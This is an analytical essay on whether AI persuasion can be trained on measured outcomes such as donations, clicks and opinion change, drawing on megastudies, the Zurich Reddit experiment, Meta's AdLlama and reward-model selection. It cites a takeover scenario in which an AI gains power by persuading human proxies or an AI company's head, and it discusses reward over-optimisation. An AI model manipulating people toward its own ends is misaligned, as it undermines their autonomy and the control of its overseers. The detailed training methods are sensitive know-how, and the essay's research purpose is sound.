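# Persuasion as a skill that is hard to judge but can be trained on measured outcomes

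## The argument that persuasion can be trained without a judge of quality

Persuasion is influence by communication on what a person believes or does. Advertisers, political campaigns and charities depend on it, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write persuasive text and hold persuasive conversations. Research on AI uses the word broadly, to include manipulation, which works, roughly, by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning. The reason, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), is that people or systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix honest argument with manipulation, and there may be no clear line between the two, as when a speaker picks only the facts that suit the case.

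AI developers can improve a skill quickly when a computer can check the results. They can count how many people a message persuades, although nobody can reliably predict that number by reading the message. Some writers on AI risk have concluded that developers could train persuasive ability on such counts, without anyone judging whether a message is good. If they are right, persuasion could advance ahead of diplomacy or moral philosophy, where no comparable count exists.

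### How a score trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict a vast body of text (pre-training). Much of the later training (post-training) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and some procedure gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a good answer or explain what was wrong with a bad one.

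Suppose a model answers the same question four times and is right once. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The right answer stands 0.75 above the average, so its probability goes up; the wrong ones stand 0.25 below, and theirs goes down. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, write this step in simplified form as

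$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $A$ is the answer's distance above or below the average score, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Any number can serve as the score, be it a test result, a reader's rating or a sum of money.

What the model learns therefore depends on where its scores come from. A verifier checks an answer and returns a score. Examples include an answer key, a proof checker and a unit test (a small program that runs code and compares the result with the expected one). Verifiers take little compute, and Ye and Benton credit training on them with substantial gains in mathematical reasoning, logic puzzles and code.

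The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), claiming that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Preparation can give a task some of these properties. Reading code for errors is tedious, but someone who has written enough test cases can check any submission quickly. Other tasks remain hard to verify. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet invented in a moment would take years to test.

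Wei calls this a law but does not measure the proportionality. His main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but he notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. The solved benchmarks are therefore good evidence that AI solves verifiable tasks quickly, but they provide little evidence about tasks that are harder to verify.

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy put the same idea in terms of practice, writing that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Otherwise, developers have to train it to imitate human examples or hope that ability carries over from other training. He places creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag. His examples of fast progress include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. Viewing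 time is a record of what people did and has no correct answer.

### A proof, a short story and a fundraising message

A task is hard to verify when there is no easy, reliable way to test whether an answer is good. Writing, strategy and persuasion are often called fuzzy skills because individual outputs are hard to grade. Such skills can still be trained, but doing so can take many scores, as Ye and Benton's experiment illustrates. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to write 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan the first experiment of an AI safety research project. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, critiquing and scoring each output. Training directly on those scores, on the order of 100,000 of them, raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans.

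Ye and Benton then replaced the expert with a grader no stronger than the model in training. This recovered only 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans before over-optimisation set in, meaning that the model's scores from its grader kept rising while the expert's scores fell. Retraining the weak grader at intervals on the expert's written criticism worked much better, and for stories it recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert samples. The quality of the grading had limited the training, and the model learned readily once the grading was good. But the 39-point gain for stories measures how much more a Claude model liked them, and human readers might have disagreed.

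The problem hardly arises with mathematical proofs, because a proof checker can directly test every step of a proof written in a formal language. Short stories have no equivalent test. Critics can rate a story, but they disagree, and even the Claude model in the experiment gave the same story scores that varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Sales figures would be less disputable, but few critics would accept them as a measure of literary merit.

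A fundraising message is as hard to judge by eye as a story, but its purpose is to raise money, which can be measured. A charity can send the message to people picked at random, send nothing or a different message to others, and compare the average donation. Jack Clark (2026) described an experiment by British and American researchers that scored persuasion in much this way in the June issue of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 462*. People held a text conversation with either an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 10.8 percentage points more of the bonus, or about 11 pence. A related experiment measured agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, instead of donations. Neither experiment required anyone to judge which conversation was the better piece of persuasion.

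By Wei's criteria, the fundraising message falls between the story and the proof. The amount donated is indisputable, donations vary in size, and a thousand conversations can run at once. But each conversation takes minutes and costs money. A single donation is also weak evidence that the message worked, since the donor might have given anyway. Separating the message's effect from the noise requires an average over many people.

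### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Reading a message does not tell us reliably whether it will persuade.
2. We can measure its effect on people.
3. Such measurements can train a system.
4. What we measure is close enough to the beliefs and behaviour that matter.
5. The skill gained carries over to dangerous uses.

The conclusion is that the lack of a verifier slows progress in persuasion less than in other fuzzy skills, such as fiction or strategy. This could be true even if persuasion improved much more slowly than mathematics. The first three premises lead only to a system that is good at producing high numbers, whether clicks, pence or points on an opinion scale, so any danger must come from the last two premises.

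Ye and Benton's mathematics gives some support to premise 4, that an imperfect measurement can be close enough. When a model trains on a stand-in for the score its developers really want, the true score changes in one step by approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{true}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{true}}\,A_{\text{stand-in}}\right]$$

This is positive whenever answers that do well on the stand-in also tend to do well on the true measure. A loose correlation between what people say after a conversation and what they believe a month later would therefore be enough to start with. But the formula describes only one small step. In Ye and Benton's runs, the correlation weakened as training went on, and in some later rounds the true score fell even while the correlation was still positive. A system trained on agreement at the end of a chat might change minds at first but later become expert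 at getting people to agree out of politeness.

Premise 5, that the skill carries over to dangerous uses, has less support. The LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a hypothetical AI that gains power by backing whichever of its many human proxies make progress, or by winning over the head of an AI company. As evidence that people are open to such influence, the post cites some users of existing chatbots who have already wrecked their lives under it. That is a reason to worry about susceptible people and long attachments, but it doesn't show whether practice on short chats with paid strangers would teach a system to win over a chief executive.

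Writers on AI risk made the core of this argument years before anyone used the term "verifier's law". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo began with Wei Dai's earlier worry about systems that would find the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience, then described how such systems might improve. He argued that language models had made it easy to measure things as nuanced as a user's ideology, so developers could use those measurements as training targets. Past propagandists learned from slow, noisy signals, if they learned at all, whereas a system talking with millions of people could learn from all of them constantly. It could also refine complicated strategies that no human has the data or time to get right. Kokotajlo still expected progress to be slow and gradual, and defences to improve too.

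The closest early version of this argument is Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. It argues that persuasion and engagement suit machine learning because results come quickly and feedback is plentiful. Developers could get that feedback from A/B tests, which show different versions to different people and compare the responses, or by paying people to chat with a system and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour, a ten-minute chat costs about $3.33, so $100 million would buy 30 million of them. At that price, the 100,000 or so scores behind Ye and Benton's largest gains would cost around $330,000. One person's change of opinion is probably a much noisier measure than a Claude model's grade, so a comparable gain would cost more.

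Barnes was unsure of her own conclusion. She wrote that a question asked straight after a conversation makes a poor reward, because it captures a short-term effect and because people do not always believe what they say they believe. She also expected few easy gains in persuasion, since evolution probably selected people for resisting manipulation as well as for practising it. She counted an AI as highly competent at persuasion if a person who knew it might be lying, and who talked to it for as long as they liked, had an even chance of trusting it above other sources for the next few days. She gave a 15% probability that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, this would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon planning, and called her estimates "very made-up numbers".

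### The claim that nothing can measure it at scale

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026) that he could not understand why anyone would expect advanced AI to remain unpersuasive. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that there had been no progress towards superpersuasion, meaning ordinary talk that wins over most people, since about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. If anything, the commenter thought, AI had become less persuasive as readers learned to spot its text. The commenter's explanation was that developers have no scalable way to measure how persuasive a given response was, so they cannot improve the skill step by step in post-training, and pre-training alone does not produce it. The commenter added that social media reach and similar metrics are no substitute for such a measure.

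Someone who makes this objection agrees that reading a message is not enough, but denies premise 2, that we can measure the effect, at least at the scale training needs. Without premise 2, premise 3 fails too. The remark about social media challenges premise 4. Platforms have plenty of reach figures, so the complaint must be that these measure the wrong thing.

The experiments that Clark describes, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, make it hard to deny outright that persuasion can be measured. But they measured the effect of whole conversations, and the commenter asked for the persuasiveness of a single response. The results are also mixed on whether newer models persuade better. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 persuaded best, but GPT-4o was in the next group with the much newer GPT-5.4. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead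 of 4.1 percentage points over coached champion debaters disappeared. An advantage that depends on delivering a lot of information quickly looks like a by-product of general ability, so it is weak evidence that anyone has trained, or could train, a system on persuasion scores.

That would hardly matter to Mowshowitz, who expects an advanced system to combine the skills of many different people with faster access to information. That route to persuasive AI needs no measured outcomes. He and the commenter disagree about whether persuasion comes with general capability. Barnes disagrees with the commenter about measurement, though less than it first appears, because she also distrusts what people say at the end of a chat. She thought that follow-up surveys and records of how people behave over months of using a product could supply a better signal, while the commenter holds that no signal available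 in bulk is good enough.

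## Judging a message and measuring its effect

Political campaigns pay consultants to predict which messages will persuade people. If consultants could predict this well, premise 1 would be false, and a developer could train a system on their ratings without measuring anyone's response. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement by asking people to forecast the results of large experiments.

### Forecasts set against results

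Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested 172 written messages on 21 political issues, such as legalizing marijuana and cancelling student debt. Campaigners had already used all of the messages, for instance in voter guides or on social media. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three of the issues or no messages, then asked everyone for their opinions (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). They used the answers to estimate how much each message had changed people's opinions.

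They also asked 1,524 political practitioners, nine in ten of whom worked on messaging, and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers corrected for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reports from an interview with Broockman that the practitioners also disagreed with each other rather than sharing a mistaken theory.

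Forecasters have done little better with messages meant to change behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from megastudies, which test many treatments at once on one large group of people and compare them on the same outcome. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, tested eight sets of text messages on 3.66 million customers of the American pharmacy chain CVS. All eight urged people to get a Covid booster, and one also offered a free ride to and from the pharmacy. Among customers who received no message, 5.09% got a booster at CVS within 30 days. The messages raised that figure by 1.05 percentage points on average.

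The researchers showed the messages to 199 laypeople and 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs, and asked them to forecast the vaccination rate for each. The scientists' forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.24 and the laypeople's at −0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Both groups expected the free ride to work best, but it came seventh out of eight. Both also overestimated every message's effect, the scientists by two to seven times and the laypeople by six to 21 times.

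With only eight messages, the correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The biggest mistake also concerned a free ride, which is an incentive rather than a choice of wording. But earlier megastudies had similar results. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) tested 54 programmes to get gym members to exercise more. Of these, 45% worked, but the judges' forecasts failed to identify the best ones. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes another, in which nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers received either one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. The most effective message told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Neither experts nor laypeople had expected it to win, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative.

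Some forecasters have done better. In *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions*, 1,181 people predicted the results of an experiment that tested 75 possible effects on the political attitudes of 32,059 people, including their support for partisan violence. Academics and practitioners both outperformed the public. Academics were better at predicting what would fail, and practitioners were better at predicting what would work best. *Politicizing mask-wearing* compared 1,034 people's forecasts with the measured effects of seven messages about masks. The forecasts correlated with the results, and experts again outperformed laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

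Judgement therefore carries some information, at least about whether something will work at all. At CVS all the messages worked, and the best and worst differed by only 0.26 percentage points. Reinforcement learning is closer to the CVS case, because the score has to distinguish between attempts at the same task that may be very similar. Premise 1 looks strongest for comparisons between similar options.

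Asking the intended audience which messages they find persuasive does not reliably identify the ones that work. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several messages about Covid precautions as more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then showed four of the messages to separate groups of people. Across three studies, none consistently increased people's intentions to follow the guidelines more than the standard message did. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research showing that people often like the messages that persuade them, but that making a message more likeable does not necessarily make it more persuasive.

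### What a randomized experiment measures

Instead of judging a message, researchers can measure its effect. Suppose a woman reads an appeal for a new railway and then rates her support at 60 out of 100. The appeal's effect on her is the difference between 60 and the rating she would have given without reading it. Nobody can observe that second rating, because she has read the appeal. In general, the effect of a message on person $i$ is $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$, where $Y_i(1)$ is the person's answer with the message and $Y_i(0)$ is the answer without it. Researchers can record only one of these answers for each person.

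Random assignment gets round this by giving up on individuals. If a coin toss decides who reads the appeal, the readers and the non-readers will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including what they would have said without it. The difference between the two groups' average answers then estimates the average effect:

$$\text{estimated effect}=\bar Y_{\text{message}}-\bar Y_{\text{control}}$$

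If readers average 54 and the others 51, the estimate is 3 points.

A unit test gives a usually repeatable result for the single program it runs, whereas an experiment on people gives only an average, which hides differences between them. An average gain of 1 point could mean that everyone moved up by 1 point, or that half moved up by 5 and half moved down by 3.

Random assignment can also fail if the message affects who supplies an answer. If an irritating video makes people who disagree with it close the survey, the remaining viewers will look more favourable than the control group even if nobody changed their mind. Duckworth and Milkman therefore recommend outcomes that researchers can record for every participant. CVS had a vaccination record for everyone in its experiment, whether or not they had opened the text message.

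### How many people it takes

Chance alone will make two groups differ a little. If each group has $n$ people and individual answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. Researchers commonly want no more than a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $\delta$. For that, $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

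$$n\approx\frac{2\times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a click or a vote, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who say yes. The inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Outcome | Assumed starting point | Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
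|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a 0–100 scale | standard deviation of 15 | 1 point | 3,600 people |
| Clicks on a headline | click rate of 2.0% | 0.1 percentage points | about 314,000 views |
| Turnout at an election | half of people vote | 1 percentage point | 40,000 voters |

Broockman and colleagues' forecasting study had 67,215 answers for 172 messages, or fewer than 400 per message. With groups that size and a standard deviation of 15, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 3 points or more. Their estimates for individual messages were so noisy that even a perfect forecaster would not have matched them exactly, so the practitioners may be somewhat better at forecasting than they looked. At CVS, most groups had about 490,000 people, which was more than enough to tell the best message from the worst, but the researchers still could not say which of the top three was best.

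The simplest way for experimenters to reduce the sample they need is to ask people's opinion before the message as well as after, since much of the variation in final opinions was there at the start. If the two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required sample by $1-\rho^2$. For example, if opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 1-point effect takes 14,400 people per group without the adjustment, but about 3,500 with it if the correlation is 0.87.

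Testing messages together also requires fewer participants. Testing 22 messages separately takes 44 groups, because each message needs its own control group, but a megastudy with a shared control group needs only 23. Researchers can also pool messages that share a feature. In the Walmart experiment, they compared all the treatments that sent several messages with all those that sent one, and found that repetition helped. With the same participants, pooling lets researchers estimate the effect of a shared feature more precisely than the effect of any one message.

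A third way to test messages on fewer people is adaptive allocation, which sends more people to the messages that do well early on. Suppose a campaign has 16 messages and wants 3,600 readers for the best of them. Giving every message that many would take 57,600 people. The campaign could instead show each message to 900 people, drop the worse half, show the remaining messages to 900 more people each, and repeat until two messages have had 3,600 readers each. This would take 27,000 people in total. The risk is that a good message does badly by chance in the first round and gets dropped.

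Any procedure that picks a winning message tends to overstate that message's effect, because the top message has usually had some luck as well as merit. Duckworth and Milkman call this the winner's curse and recommend adjusting the winner's estimated effect downward. At CVS the adjustment only lowered the estimate from 1.20 to 1.18 percentage points, because the groups were large.

These figures partly support the LessWrong commenter's objection that developers cannot measure the persuasiveness of a given response at scale. Measuring a 1-point effect takes 7,200 people across the two groups, which costs $24,000 at Barnes's price of $3.33 a chat. No developer could afford to do this for every response a model writes in training. But the formula gives the cost of being fairly sure about one comparison. Someone choosing between messages only needs to do better than guessing, and a small, noisy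 test can help with that.

### Campaigns and websites that already test

American campaigns have been running such tests for years. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) obtained every test of a candidate's video advertisements that the company Swayable ran for its clients in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 617 advertisements by 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns, and over 500,000 respondents. Swayable showed each respondent either one of a campaign's advertisements or an unrelated public service film, such as one about texting while driving, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Because Hewitt and colleagues had the full archive, campaigns could not withhold tests of advertisements that had failed.

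The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale in the 2018 races. In 2020 it raised support by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. After removing the variation due to chance, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the true effects was roughly half the average. An advertisement 50% better than average was therefore ordinary, although in the presidential race that advantage was only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

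Research assistants then coded each advertisement for features that scholars or consultants believe matter, such as its tone, its use of facts and who delivers the message. Almost none of these features consistently predicted success. Of 39 comparisons, only one gave a statistically significant result in the same direction in every set of races where the researchers could test it: pushier advertisements made people view a candidate more favourably, though they were not consistently better at winning votes. Features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020. These findings support premise 1, as the forecasting experiments do, but here the researchers already had the results when they looked for patterns.

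Hewitt and colleagues also simulated how a campaign should divide its money between testing and airtime. In each simulation the campaign ran the advertisement that tested best, which was sometimes the wrong one because of sampling error. With media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million, campaigns won the most votes by spending about 10–13% on making and testing alternatives. They gained from testing even without proof that the advertisement they chose was better. On the assumptions behind the table above, proving that one advertisement is 0.3 points better than another would take 40,000 people per advertisement.

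The simulations assume that when an advertisement runs on television, the advantage it had in a survey shrinks in proportion to its overall effect. Hewitt and colleagues say nobody has tested this assumption directly. The shrinkage may be severe. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate is zero.

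Websites can test on a larger scale because they record clicks anyway. In the 2010s the American site Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same story, and researchers have since released an archive of tens of thousands of these tests. A busy site can get the 314,000 views per headline in the table from its ordinary traffic. Meta has used click data to train a model that writes advertisements. A click shows that a headline attracted attention, but doesn't show what the reader thought of the story.

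### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". This record of persuasion is unusual because the person who changed their mind also identifies the comment responsible. However, it relies on the poster's own account of what moved them rather than a control group, and that account may reflect courtesy or a small concession as well as a real change of view.

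Researchers at the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how persuasive AI was, without telling the people it was replying to. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that their AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For some, the AI saw only the post. For others, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

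The researchers claimed that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. Its replies won a delta 18% of the time when written with personal information, 17% without it, and 9% when they came from the specially trained model, compared with 3% for human comments. Only a small minority of the forum's regular commenters had done as well as the two better versions.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The researchers did not randomly assign any posts to a human reply, so the 3% is an average over whatever people chose to write, including hasty remarks, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts. They also excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061. If losing an argument made people more or less likely to delete their posts, this would bias the results.

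The comparisons among the three AI versions are fairer, since each post was randomly assigned to a version, but the groups were small. If the 478 posts divided evenly, each group had about 160, enough to reliably detect only differences of around 12 percentage points or more. The experiment therefore cannot rule out an effect of personal information. The low score of the model trained on winning comments is more interesting, though luck may have played some part. That model had learned to imitate text that had succeeded before, but was not rewarded for winning deltas itself. The other two versions also drew on several different models, so the extra training may not be the only reason for the gap.

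The researchers had approval from a university ethics committee and planned to tell the forum once the experiment was over. When they did, the moderators complained to the university that members had not consented to take part. The moderators made the matter public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results.

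## Training language models on clicks and attitude change

Developers need a score for every message a model writes if they want to reward it for persuasion, which the Zurich researchers did not try. Running a precise experiment on each message would be too expensive, but developers can train a reward model on past outcomes to predict how well a new message will do. The reward model can then score millions of messages without anyone having to read them.

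A reward model combines weak evidence from many messages, though it doesn't make any single measurement more precise. The Walmart researchers similarly pooled text messages that shared a feature, but a reward model has to find the relevant features itself. Meta has tried using a reward model with clicks on advertisements, and a group of British and American researchers has tried it with changes in political opinion. Both then tested the results on people.

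### Meta's advertisement writer

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool called Text Generation, in which a language model suggests other versions of text the advertiser types in. The advertiser can edit or ignore these, or select up to five versions to run, and Facebook's delivery system then favours the ones that do best. When Meta released the tool in November 2023, its model had been trained to imitate curated advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

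The training data came from advertisers who had written several versions of an advertisement's main text without changing the picture, title or target audience. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each. They paired texts from the same advertisement and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs.

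To turn the pairs into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that also underlies some chess ratings. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of text $y$ for prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ does better than $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

If two texts score 1.2 and 0.9, for example, the difference is 0.3 and the first has a 57% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

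$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser. The penalty is large when the reward model gave the actual winner a low probability.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything that helps both texts equally, such as an attractive picture, cancels out. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict each text's click rate, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because click rates vary greatly between kinds of business. The model can reduce its errors by learning that restaurants and estate agents get different rates, but this doesn't help it choose between two texts for the same restaurant.

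On pairs held back from training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the pairs must have been labeled with the wrong winner, so the model may outperform the political practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study by more than this score suggests. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each has 2,000 views, the worse one will get more clicks over a third of the time. Facebook's delivery system may also have shown the two texts to different kinds of people, which would bias the comparison in a way that random assignment would not. Still, a reward model that is often wrong can improve a writer, as long as its errors aren't all biased in the same direction.

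### Reinforcement learning on predicted clicks

The researchers then used the reward model's scores to train the writer, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with a common reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In slightly simplified notation, PPO looked for the writer $\pi$ that maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)-\alpha\,\text{length}(y)\right]$$

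The first term is the predicted performance. The second penalises the writer for moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the texts the writer now produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the writer produces more texts that the reference model would rarely write. The last term penalises length, because the writer's texts otherwise tended to be too long. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties.

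These penalties didn't prevent over-optimisation, which Ye and Benton had also encountered. After enough training, the writer's scores kept rising, but its texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version from earlier in the run, using a second reward model trained on different data. Nobody had to judge the 7 million pairs, but this choice also relied on a small number of human judgements.

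From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama ($p=0.0296$), equivalent to a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so there is reasonable evidence of some improvement, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Comparing total clicks and views without adjusting for the advertisers' earlier results gave rates of 3.04% and 3.44%.

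Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations (an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8), but no more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. More variations also give Facebook's delivery system more to choose from, so part of the rise in clicks may have come from better selection rather than better writing. This hardly matters to a business, but it means that 6.7% could overstate how much better AdLlama writes.

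Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers usually want purchases, but they used clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier. For rare outcomes, the number of views needed to detect a given percentage improvement is inversely proportional to the outcome's rate. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, detecting a 6.7% rise in purchases would take about 50 times as many views as detecting the same rise in clicks. Meta therefore trained AdLlama on a proxy outcome, a response used in place of one that is too rare, late or hidden to measure. The experiment does not show that AdLlama increased sales.

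### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Facebook collects clicks in the course of its ordinary business, but measuring each change of opinion takes several minutes of someone's time. There is therefore much less data for training a reward model on opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built one from political conversations between language models and people in Britain in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. *Science* has published the study, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

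The preprint reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, covering 707 political issues and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them toward one side. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the statements again. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, adjusting for initial opinions.

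Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and the rate differed somewhat between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that these people had not changed their minds at all, and the main results were nearly the same.

The researchers used the first experiment to collect training data for two methods. The simpler one was imitation, in which they trained models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. For the other, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the speaking model drafted 12 replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, then sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is called best-of-$k$ selection, where $k$ is the number of drafts.

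This method estimates the persuasiveness of a single response, which the LessWrong commenter thought developers could not measure at scale. Each training conversation had only one result, measured at the end, and it depended heavily on who the person was. But when the reward model compares 12 drafts for the same turn, the person and the earlier conversation are the same for all of them, like the picture in each of Meta's pairs of advertisements, so the differences in score come mostly from the drafts.

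Hackenburg and colleagues tried both methods on two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Choosing replies with the reward model increased the persuasive effect by an average of 2.32 percentage points but made the replies slightly less accurate. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For comparison, the average campaign video in Hewitt and colleagues' archive raised a candidate's support by 2.3 points in 2018, although opinions on a little-discussed policy are probably easier to change than support for a candidate.

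Imitation added only 0.26 points, not a statistically significant gain. One possible explanation is that very successful conversations owe a lot to luck. Some people were about to change their minds anyway, and a model trained to imitate their conversations learns to repeat whatever they happened to be told. Imitation also ignores failed conversations, so the model cannot distinguish what persuades people from what appears in every conversation. The same two problems could have contributed to the poor results of the Zurich model trained on winning comments.

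The reward model had a much smaller effect on models that had already been through their developers' own post-training, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. It made no detectable difference to them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice among them to matter much.

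A simple approximation shows why that would matter. Suppose the persuasive effects of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with those effects. The expected gain from choosing one reply is then

$$\text{gain}\approx\rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ random draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 1.6 for 12 drafts, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. If the drafts are nearly identical, $\sigma$ is close to zero and the reward model can't help, however accurate it is. Extra drafts also bring rapidly diminishing returns. The increase from 12 to 20 raises the expected gain by only about 15%, so it is unlikely to explain the better result in the third experiment.

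### What full training might add

Best-of-$k$ selection chooses among replies from the speaking model without changing the model, so at any one turn it can make a reply at most $k$ times as likely. With $k = 20$, a brilliant argument that the model would produce once in a million attempts would turn up at most 20 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training changes what the model writes in the next. In principle, it could make that argument the model's usual reply.

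Hackenburg and colleagues give another reason their figure is probably a lower bound. In each conversation, the model had instructions to follow one of eight randomly assigned approaches, such as telling stories or presenting facts, so all the drafts followed the same approach. The reward model could pick the best story, but it couldn't switch to facts when facts would have worked better on that person. In the formula, allowing that choice would increase $\sigma$.

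Full training would also bring back the problem Meta ran into. With 12 drafts from a sensible model, the worst the reward model can do is choose the least persuasive of 12 sensible replies. Reinforcement learning would keep pushing the model toward replies that earn high scores, including ones that score highly only because of the reward model's mistakes. A reward model trained on 56,283 conversations probably makes plenty of mistakes. Full training could well beat 2.32 points if someone checked it against new conversations during training, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

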